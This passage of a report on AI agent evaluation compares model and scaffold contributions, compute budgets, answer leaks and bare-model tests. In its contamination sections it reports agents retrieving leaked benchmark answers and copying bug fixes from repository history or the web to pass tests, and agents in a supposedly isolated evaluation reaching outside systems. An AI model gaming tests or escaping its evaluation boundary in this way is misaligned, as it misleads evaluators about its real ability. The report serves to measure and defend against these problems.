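The share also doesn't predict what will happen if someone changes one part. In the invented example, the scaffold's share is 20 points. Adding the rich scaffold to the old model raises the score by only 10 points, while returning to the simple scaffold with the new model lowers it by 30, so the share is the wrong figure to use for either decision.

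*CO-GRAFT* (2026) reports a real case in which a part's Shapley value was very different from what the part added by itself. The paper divides a search agent's work into four roles, including reasoning and decision-making, and measures the gain from further training for all 16 combinations of roles. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, using the trained version only for reasoning added 0.1 points, but the Shapley value of reasoning was 10.3 points, almost all of it from interactions, mainly with decision-making. With Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, using the trained version only for reasoning added 18.8 points and the Shapley value was 20.6, so in that case the Shapley value was a fair guide to what reasoning could add by itself.

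The split also depends on the starting point of the comparison. Suppose it starts with no model and no scaffold, and the complete agent scores 70%. If neither part scores anything without the other, all 70 points come from their interaction, and the Shapley value gives 35 to each part, regardless of how good either one is. If an evaluator then counts the scaffold's tools and its instructions as separate parts, and the agent scores nothing if any of the three is missing, the model's share falls from 35 points to about 23, even though the agent is the same. Shapley shares are therefore more informative when each part is compared with a working alternative, such as an older model or a simpler scaffold.

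### Corral: three models in two scaffolds

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, also varied the model and the scaffold independently, and concluded that the scaffold hardly matters. Their test framework, Corral, covers eight scientific domains. Some, such as running molecular simulations, mostly require the agent to follow a known procedure correctly, while others, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, require it to form hypotheses and design tests for them. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds, with more than 25,000 runs across the project.

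They also gave each model separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires. They then built a statistical model that predicted success from these results, the task, the scaffold and how detailed the tool descriptions were. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance the statistical model explained, the task's domain and breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

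The 1.5% figure covers a narrow choice between two scaffolds. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single text. In the other, the model sends its requests in a structured format that the developer's interface reads. Ríos-García and colleagues treat tools as part of the environment, so every agent had the same ones. The tools therefore could not add to the scaffold's share of the variance, even though the agents could not have done the tasks without them. In Starace's experiment, by contrast, the scaffolds differed in their tools, their prompts and the number of roles the model played.

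The 41.4% may also include some differences between domains, because Ríos-García and colleagues estimated reasoning ability separately for each model in each domain. It is therefore not quite the model's share, although the paper's abstract presents it that way.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that what a scaffold puts into the prompt can matter a great deal. The researchers replayed part of an earlier successful run before the agent began. In the more procedural domains, one or two replayed steps were enough to beat the usual success rate. In the domains that required hypotheses, the agent improved only after receiving nearly the whole run. Ríos-García and colleagues call this an extreme form of scaffolding and infer that scaffolds alone cannot repair poor reasoning. That inference is reasonable for the harder domains, but the replayed steps came from a solution outside the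 system, which an ordinary scaffold would not have.

### One model in 35 releases of a scaffold

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether scaffolds get better with each release, as developers usually assume. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, with the same model on their own server, which ruled out silent updates to the model. Each release had two attempts at each of 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified.

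The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant upward trend. Some of the best scores came from the earliest versions. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. Two releases a day apart both solved 26% of the tasks, but the newer one used 52% more tokens. Between those two releases, the developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results appear in the prompt. Both changes had passed the project's automatic checks, which test whether the software runs, not how well the agent works.

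The two rounds of attempts gave similar results overall, which shows that neither round was systematically better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue from this that the differences between releases cannot be random, but it does not rule out chance. The two attempts at a task disagreed 12.3% of the time, which implies that chance alone gives each release's score a standard error of about 2.5 points. With that error, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual span was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, but by less than the span suggests.

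The scores may also have failed to rise for reasons other than a lack of progress. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, and later releases made more calls to the model, so they may have run out of time more often. The developers may also have tuned later releases for newer models. Holding the model fixed shows how the scaffold's performance changed with that model, but the interactions between models and scaffolds on GAIA suggest that another model might have shown a different trend.

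### Estimates from public leaderboards

Crossed experiments are expensive, so other researchers have tried to separate models from scaffolds using existing scores. Gundlach and colleagues did this with HAL's data on 18 models. They first predicted each score, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the price of the run, which explained about 52% of the variance. Then they added either model names or scaffold names. The scaffold names improved the prediction more, so they conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models do.

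This conclusion is about performance at a given price, and it does not show that scaffolds matter more than models for the score itself. Better models tend to cost more, so adjusting for price before comparing models removes part of the difference between them. The comparison is sensible for someone with a fixed budget, and the effects can be large. In some cases a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist one for about a hundredth of the cost.

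Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the data. HAL uses most of its scaffolds on only one benchmark, so the estimated effect of a scaffold is mainly its lead over HAL's generalist scaffold on that benchmark. A fault in the generalist scaffold, like the one that probably caused o3 to score zero on HAL's 50 bug reports, makes every alternative look better.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 attempts from HAL task by task, without adjusting for price. They found about even odds that scores vary more between models than between scaffolds, so the same leaderboard does not firmly establish which of the two varies more.

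Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, studied two coding leaderboards with a formula that includes an interaction:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

The pair term is the part of the score that the model's and the scaffold's separate contributions don't explain. It includes the interaction between them, chance, and unrecorded differences such as a newer version of the scaffold. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) had used a similar formula without a pair term to predict how untested combinations would perform. Bulut found that the term was small but could not be left out.

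For the full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Bulut's formula attributes 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the pairing. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold have only ever run together, their separate effects cannot be determined from their scores, and the split comes mostly from the statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, and the scaffold's fell to 14%. These estimates are rough, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share.

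Terminal-Bench has many more models tested in several scaffolds, and there the split was 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pair, with much narrower intervals. However, teams choose which combinations to submit to these leaderboards and are unlikely to enter one that works badly, which could make scaffolds look more alike than they would in a random sample.

### Why the estimates disagree

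Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a share of variance and a gap between two scores measure different things. The share depends on all the systems in the data. In Bulut's smaller sample, from SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold's share was 14%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that a single model's scores on that benchmark can differ by as much as 29.8 points between scaffolds. Both figures can be correct if scores vary even more between the models on the leaderboard.

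A simple division of the variance in Starace's Level 2 scores shows that the choice of models has a particularly strong effect. The table compares the results for all five models with those for the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Two rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding, and the interaction term includes chance variation.

| Models and treatment of crashes | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
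|---|---|---|---|
| All five, crashes left out | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Three flagships, crashes left out | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| All five, crashes counted as wrong | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Three flagships, crashes counted as wrong | 61% | 27% | 13% |

Leaving out Haiku and Sonnet reduces the model's share from 75% to 5%, though no score changes. The fall is smaller but still large if crashes are counted as wrong. The range of models compared explains much of why the model matters more than the scaffold in Corral and in Bulut's leaderboards. Corral includes GPT-4o, released in 2024, alongside a much stronger Claude model, and the SWE-bench runs span almost three years of progress. Zhang and colleagues, who found that the scaffold mattered more, compared models with similar scores.

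The range of scaffolds matters in the same way. Corral's two scaffolds differ in how the model expresses a request, and the 35 releases of Qwen Code are versions of one program, while Starace's scaffolds differ more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Bandel and colleagues that crossed five models with five quite different agent designs on six benchmarks. Among the commercial models, the choice of model still explained more of the variation than the choice of agent design, so varying the scaffolds widely is not enough to make them explain more than the models do.

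The choice of scaffold matters more on some tasks than on others, even when the models and scaffolds stay the same. In its best scaffold, Opus answered about 84% of the questions at both Level 1 and Level 2 of GAIA. In ReAct it answered 83% at Level 1 and 56% at Level 2, where the questions are harder. Hardy and colleagues measured how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench.

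The high figure for CORE-Bench is surprising, because Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation there between the rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code. The choice of models and scaffolds probably explains the discrepancy. Carlini ran four Claude models in Claude Code, and four of their six pairs rank in a different order in CORE-Agent. The estimate by Hardy and colleagues draws on 34 model configurations and three scaffolds, and most of those models never ran in Claude Code.

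Tasks, models and scaffolds all contribute to the disagreement, but the studies differ in all three at once, so nobody can say how much each contributes. To find out, someone would have to run the same models in both Corral's and Starace's scaffolds, on both sets of tasks.

Adding more tasks to the existing leaderboards would help much less. According to Hardy and colleagues, a ranking of models from an unlimited number of tasks still has a reliability of only

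*M* / (*M* + *I* / *n*),

where *M* is the variance between models, *I* is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between the models. For Online-Mind2Web, which HAL runs in two scaffolds, the estimate is 0.148 with the present 300 tasks and 0.153 with infinitely many. By the same formula, four scaffolds would raise that limit to about 0.27.

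## Inputs the score does not show: computing and leaked answers

A leaderboard usually lists a model, a scaffold and a score, but often leaves out how much computing the agent used and whether the agent came across any answers during the test. Either can raise the score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two people check published evaluation documents for these details. Only 13% of the documents gave the budget for elicitation, and none dealt with all five kinds of leak that Angulo and colleagues distinguish. The two checkers often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

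### Similar scores, different amounts of computing

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of the command-line test Terminal-Bench. Each combination of model and scaffold had one attempt of up to 15 minutes per task. The token figures below include failed attempts, because whoever runs the agent pays for those too.

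| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The same model's scores differ by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Even the 8-point gap could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18. Tokens per solved task differ by a factor of about 40.

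That factor is probably much too high. Goose's figures imply only 500 to 750 tokens per turn, where a turn is roughly one request to the model. An agent normally resends its instructions, tool definitions and history with every request, which takes far more tokens than that. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured about 1,400 tokens in the first request even for the very plain mini-SWE-agent. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different kind of record than the other two totals, and it may leave out most of the repeated text. They mention token accounting as a possible cause of the gap but still call the ratio robust.

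Vats and Golev counted tokens in the same way for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, and the two counts differ by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides another check, because it tested both Goose and OpenCode with ten models on 274 tasks of ordinary computer work. OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose, and the highest ratio came from a model that did very badly in Goose.

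The basic finding still holds with these smaller numbers. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same system. Switching models changed it on 26%. Yet with one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, while with some others it cost less than 10% more.

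*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also reports that the scaffold's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the scaffold Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

### Why a score needs a budget beside it

With more computing, an agent can rerun the tests, undo a bad edit or start over. Its score is therefore one point on a curve of success against computing, and two systems with equal scores may have used very different amounts of computing.

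Liu and Han illustrate this with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They counted a finished attempt as failed if it had produced more than about 7,900 output tokens, the median for the three scaffolds together.

| Scaffold | Median output tokens per attempt | Solved, no common limit | Solved within 7,900 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6,400 | 82.7% | 53.5% |
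| OpenCode | 7,300 | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 9,900 | 82.7% | 33.7% |

The scaffolds tie without the limit and differ by up to 20 points with it. But Liu and Han applied the limit after the runs, and an agent working under a real limit might have written less, especially if the prompt mentioned it. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it tells the model its token budget.

In the Terminal-Bench Pro study, Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, but OpenCode had no turn-limit setting. The turn limit caused nine failures in Goose and 12 in OpenHands-SDK, while the time limit caused 15 in OpenCode. With only 50 tasks per model, different limits could easily have changed which scaffold came first.

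Evaluators also have to choose a unit for the budget. The next table shows Harness-Bench's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Full credit" means the agent completed every part of a task without breaking a safety rule. The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks with full credit.

| Scaffold | Full credit | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per full-credit task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
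| Hermes | 32.1% | 170,000 | $0.32 | $1.00 |
| OpenClaw | 31.0% | 150,000 | $0.32 | $1.03 |
| Goose | 29.2% | 76,000 | $0.27 | $0.94 |
| OpenCode | 27.0% | 173,000 | $0.30 | $1.10 |
| Codex | 24.8% | 288,000 | $0.38 | $1.54 |
| Nanobot | 24.8% | 806,000 | $0.95 | $3.82 |
| Claude Code | 23.0% | 135,000 | $0.35 | $1.51 |

Nanobot used nearly 11 times as many tokens as Goose but cost only three and a half times as much. The provider charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed, and much of the history an agent repeats qualifies for this discount. Claude Code used fewer tokens than OpenCode but cost more, for similar reasons.

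The best choice also depends on what counts as success. With the cheaper model GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code had the highest average score when unfinished work earned partial credit, but OpenClaw completed slightly more tasks at about 60% of the cost. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the small differences may disappear in repeat runs, but a threefold difference in cost is unlikely to be due to chance.

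Nanobot's extra computing did not lead to more finished work. Its logs with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, suggest that some of the computing went into making up for a fault in the scaffold. In 38 of 237 runs, the scaffold shortened the history so aggressively that it replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model had received the result. In one of these runs, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the same files and did not make its first edit until request 46.

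To measure what extra computing adds, evaluators have to change the computing limit and run the same tasks again. They can't estimate it from the amounts that agents happened to use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one. The extra output probably did not cause the failures, since agents tend to stop once their tests pass and carry on when they are stuck.

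### Scaffold gains as training computing

An older approach compared scaffolds with the computing that developers spend on training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training computing a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that ten times as much training computing raises a score by *b* points, and that a scaffold raises it by *g* points. The scaffold is then worth

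multiple of training computing = 10^(*g* / *b*).

If *b* is 20 and *g* is 14, the scaffold is worth about a fivefold increase. Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and similar techniques. They estimated that most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold.

This gave very different techniques a common unit, and it was a useful warning that a model could improve a good deal after training. Later experiments make it hard to assign a single multiple to a scaffold. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 9 points lower with Qwen3.8-27B, though on different sets of tasks. If *b* were 20 in both cases, switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computing with the first model and a cut of about two-thirds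 with the second.

The conversion also mixes two kinds of cost. A developer pays for training once, while a scaffold that makes more calls to the model costs more on every task. HAL and Harness-Bench instead report the score and the running cost side by side, which requires no assumption about how scores rise with training.

### Benchmark answers on the web

An agent that can search the web may find a copy of the test it is taking, which Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call search-time contamination. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. For *Search-Time Data Contamination*, they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three tests and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the questions and answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

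The agents did so for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In one log, the agent compared its own answer with one it had found and submitted the found answer.

Agents were more accurate on the leaked questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but the leaked questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The second run also showed an effect on GPQA for one agent that had not appeared in the comparison between leaked and other questions.

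The effect on the whole score is much smaller:

inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

For Humanity's Last Exam, 3.4% times 15 points is about half a point, which matters only when two systems are very close. The estimate is likely too low, because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. Scores also fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the test. That could mean there were leaks elsewhere, although newer pages can also contain information that an agent may fairly use.

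In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks on any website, using a language model to judge whether a page revealed the answer. They concentrated on medical tests because exam-preparation sites and forums copy medical questions widely. On MedMCQA, one of the older tests, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and answered about 97% of those questions correctly.

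The agent was also right on 84% of the questions where its searches had turned up pages linked to the test that revealed neither the question nor the answer. If these questions were as hard as the leaked ones, the leaks added only about 3 points to the score. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% across their tests. Web access as a whole raised the MedMCQA score by 15 points, so most of the gain came either from ordinary research or from leaks that the detector missed. The detector caught 83% of the leaks in a sample checked by hand.

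### Fixes in a repository's history

Coding tests based on old bug reports can also leak answers through the project's repository, which stores its files and a record of every change. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that some repositories given to agents still contained changes made after the bug report, including the fix. An agent could list these changes with a single command, and some copied the fix.

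The test's maintainers had thought their software hid the later history. They fixed the software and said the problem had affected only a small fraction of runs, mostly with recent models. That estimate was uncertain because at first they had no automatic way to search old runs for the problem.

In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI later explained its decision and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had similar leaks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. A language model read the transcripts of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing which had passed. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

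In one transcript from a related test, SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent tried to reproduce a bug, but the program installed on the test computer was a newer version in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

Cursor then reran the tests with the history removed and web access blocked, except to sites from which the agent could install software libraries.

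| Test and model | Routes open | Routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the score on SWE-bench Multilingual rises by 15 points with the routes open but by only 6 with them closed. More than half of the apparent progress depended on the open routes. As with the grading errors on CORE-Bench, subtracting one model's score from another's does not remove the problem, because the newer model used the routes much more.

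On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix and passed on about 55% of all tasks, but closing the routes to the fixes lowered its score by only 14 points. If this did not affect its other successes, the model solved about three-quarters of that 55% when it could no longer retrieve the fix.

Cursor prefers tests built from private repositories, such as its own CursorBench, so it has some interest in showing that public tests leak. But its own model, Composer 2.5, has the largest fall in the table. Blocking the web also removed documentation that a programmer would normally use, so leaked fixes may not explain the whole fall.

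Agents vary widely in how often they look up the fix. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it in 312 of 439 attempts. Agents with Claude models did so in 4 of 445, far less often than Opus 4.8 in Cursor's audit. The instructions may partly explain this, since Jain reports that the model tried to look up the fix more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

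Access to leaked answers does not always raise the score. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that its model did slightly worse when it was free to use the commands that show a repository's history. The paper's explanation is that the model was not good at finding fixes this way and would have done better to work on the bug.

Answers can still leak through the repository when web access is blocked. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes runs of SWE-bench Pro without internet access in which models could still reach later changes in the repository's history. All four Qwen models scored higher when the prompt included explicit instructions about using the history.

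### Solutions already in the literature

In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in previously published papers.

Finding those papers was useful, because the list had not been connected to them. But the announcement presented a successful literature search as a success at mathematics. Models have since solved problems that really were open, so the episode is weak evidence of what they can do now.

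Cutting off the web would not have been a complete safeguard here, because a model could have seen one of the papers in training and reproduced its argument offline. Angulo and colleagues distinguish answers that reach a model in training from answers that an agent acquires during a test, and isolation prevents only the second kind. Anyone who wants to credit a model with a new proof therefore also has to search for an earlier proof.

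### Closing the boundary or logging what crosses it

Evaluators can block outside sources or leave them open and log what the agent retrieves. Logging resembles Lavoisier's weighing of the air that entered his retort, but evaluators cannot subtract the effect of the retrieved material from the score as he could subtract the weight of the air. They may see from a log that an agent fetched the fix, but not whether it would have solved the task anyway. Opus 4.8 apparently could have done so in most cases, which Cursor learned only by blocking the sources and rerunning the test.

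The main argument for closing the boundary is that nobody has to recognise each leak afterwards. The block has to be technical. Liu and Han first relied on the prompt, then moved the restriction to the network after finding the 312 retrieved fixes. Angulo and colleagues likewise do not count an instruction not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the system under test obeys it.

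Closing the boundary can also remove things that an agent legitimately needs. OpenCode downloads its file-search program the first time it runs, so it lacks the program when tested offline. With one Qwen model, it solved five fewer of the 45 hardest tasks (11 percentage points) without the program than when Liu and Han installed it beforehand. A difference this small could be chance, but an evaluator who had not noticed the missing program might have blamed the scaffold's design.

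*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts a similar loss. Without the web, an agent cannot open the links or images in some bug reports, but the paper treats leaks as the greater risk. It also bans two commands that show a repository's history. Where a scaffold cannot block them, it counts any successful run that used one as a failure. Programmers often read old changes for good reasons, so this strict rule probably makes some scores too low.

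The argument for an open boundary is strongest when using outside sources is part of the job. People will use a search agent with the web, so it should be tested that way, and many Terminal-Bench tasks need internet access. Test writers cannot guarantee that no agent will ever find the answers, but logs record what happened in a particular run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report leaks with each score, and to write "unknown" if they did not check.

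Logs expose leaked answers only if the people or programs reading them recognize the leaks. Simple checks miss leaks on unfamiliar sites, and published logs can spread the answers further, as Han and colleagues warn. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation reached outside systems, so evaluators need to monitor the boundary even when they believe it is closed.

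The closed score is the better guide for ranking models or measuring progress between them, because models differ so much in how often they look up answers. Predicting how well an agent will fix new bugs is harder. The closed test removes documentation that the agent's users will give it, and the open test may supply a published fix, which won't exist for a new bug. The agent's success rate on new bugs of similar difficulty probably lies between the two scores.

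Evaluators can avoid this choice by leaving the web open and using tasks that are new or come from private repositories. The agent then has its usual sources, but there is no published fix for it to find. This works only while the answers stay private, so evaluators have to replace tasks as they leak.

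## Taking the scaffold away: what the bare model can and cannot show

Even after an evaluator has shut out leaked answers and fixed the computing budget, the scaffold may do work that people credit to the model, just as the pelican's glass supplied the solid that chemists thought came from the water. One remedy is to remove most of the scaffold and see what the model can still do.

### The case for a nearly bare test

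ComtradeBench, a test in which agents collect trade records from a simulated data service, is an extreme example of the problem. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, some of whom had helped to build the test, audited it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). On its leaderboard, Claude and Kimi, models from rival developers, both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script containing no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled every step at which a model could have gone wrong, so nobody could use the scores to choose between models.

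Differences between models are easier to see when the scaffold is small. A scaffold of a hundred lines has few features that could suit one model better than another, and few that its developers could change between one year's test and the next. Other evaluators can also reproduce the result easily. These are good reasons to use a nearly bare test for comparing models, but much weaker reasons to treat its score as the most a model can do.

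### Three levels of scaffold

The simulated service in ComtradeBench splits its records into pages, returns errors, repeats records and mixes in rows of totals. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. It always has the same three tools, which read the task, fetch a page and submit the records. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed only what makes the decisions between tool calls.

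| Level | The scaffold handles | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, paging, cleaning and submission | Little more than which query to run |
| L1 | Paging and writing the final file | Whether to retry or skip after an error |
| L2 | Only the passing of requests and results | Every step |

They also had to replace the grader, which checked the form of a submission and its log but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records in the right format scored 0.987, the same as correct records, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. The new grader uses

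*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of submitted records that are correct and recall is the share of correct records that the agent submitted.

Seven models then ran five times each on a task with duplicated records. At L0 their submissions were byte-for-byte identical, so each grader gave every model the same score, but at L2 the submissions differed.

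| Model at L2 | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Removing the scaffold but keeping the old grader would have produced partly false differences. The old grader scored GPT-5 0.18 lower than Sonnet for equally correct data, and it gave Llama more than half marks with no correct records.

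The four best models still tied under the new grader. In a larger run at L2, with eight models, five tasks and ten attempts per task, Fable 5 averaged 0.974 and the next three averaged between 0.92 and 0.94. GPT-4o averaged 0.805, and Llama and the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on every attempt. GPT-5 and Haiku had nearly the same average, but GPT-5 scored zero at least once, while Haiku's lowest score was 0.787.

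L1 was meant to isolate a single decision, but it failed. In 120 attempts by three models, no model ever chose to skip, and all of them retrieved about 83% of the records, a ceiling set by the simulated service. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that a decision can be isolated only if it is left to the model, models choose differently in practice, and the choice affects the result.

The tie at L0 was almost inevitable because a program makes all the decisions there. It shows that a scaffold can hide every difference between models, but ordinary coding scaffolds leave most decisions to the model and presumably hide much less. The same paper's evidence from an outside test is weak. On the customer-service test τ-bench, changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15, but rerunning another model in an unchanged scaffold moved its score by two.

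### Poor decisions and mechanical failures

At L1, Llama fetched about as many records as the other models. At L2, it had to clean the records and copy them all into one long tool request, and it submitted an empty list. Its zero at L2 may therefore reflect trouble with the request rather than an inability to clean data. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues warn that, for weak models, results from the lightest scaffold mix bad decisions with mechanical failures of this kind.

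Strong models fail in the same way when the list is long enough. One task required submitting 750 records of about 54 tokens each, roughly 40,000 tokens in total, but the output limit was 6,000 or 12,000 tokens, depending on the model. Even with the larger limit, a perfect agent could submit only 30% of the records, for an *F*₁ of 0.46. Fable 5 scored 0.043. The main results exclude this task because it measured the output limit.

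GPT-4o's score on the duplicates task is misleading too. It succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts. It began every attempt by requesting page 0, although the numbering starts at 1. In the 14 successes it then tried page 1, and in the 16 failures it repeated the same request until it stopped and submitted nothing. Whenever it obtained the records, it removed the duplicates perfectly. The task therefore measured recovery from a wrong page number. The error message contributed to the failures, because it included a flag recommending a retry.

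A high score with almost no scaffold is easy to interpret, since little besides the model could have produced it. A low score could have many causes, so an evaluator has to read the transcripts before attributing it to a lack of ability.

### Why some scaffold always remains

Even L2 had a prompt, three tools, a format for requests and an output limit. Without such things a model is only a file of numbers. A program has to turn the question into tokens, stop the output and find the answer in it, and each of these steps can lower the score.

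Taking the scaffold away can also move its work to the tester. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports tests in which two models trained for the scaffold SWE-agent had to write a missing piece of Django, a large web framework. In the scaffold, the model had to open the right file itself, while in the plain version the tester put the file's contents in the prompt. The larger model scored 66.6 in the plain version and 39.6 with ten steps in the scaffold, rising to 63.5 with 75 steps. The smaller one scored 5.9 and 24.5. The two versions set different tasks, because in the plain one a person had already found the relevant code.

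### Models trained inside one scaffold

Lavoisier could heat the red calx of mercury to break it down, then weigh the metal. There is no similar way to separate what a model learns in training. When a developer trains a model on records of agents working in the scaffold OpenHands, the training changes the model's parameters, and nobody knows how to remove the habits that suit OpenHands afterwards while keeping the programming skill.

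Evaluators can at least move such a model to other scaffolds. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) did this with four coding models on SWE-bench Verified, and also ran the general models these were trained from. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, starting model | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
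| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, starting model | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Training the Nebius model in OpenHands raised its score there by 24.5 points, but raised its score in mini-SWE-agent by only 6.4. An evaluator who used only mini-SWE-agent, the plainer scaffold, would have found about a quarter of the improvement. SWE-Lego was also trained in OpenHands, but it gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). SWE-Lego collapsed in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool requests.

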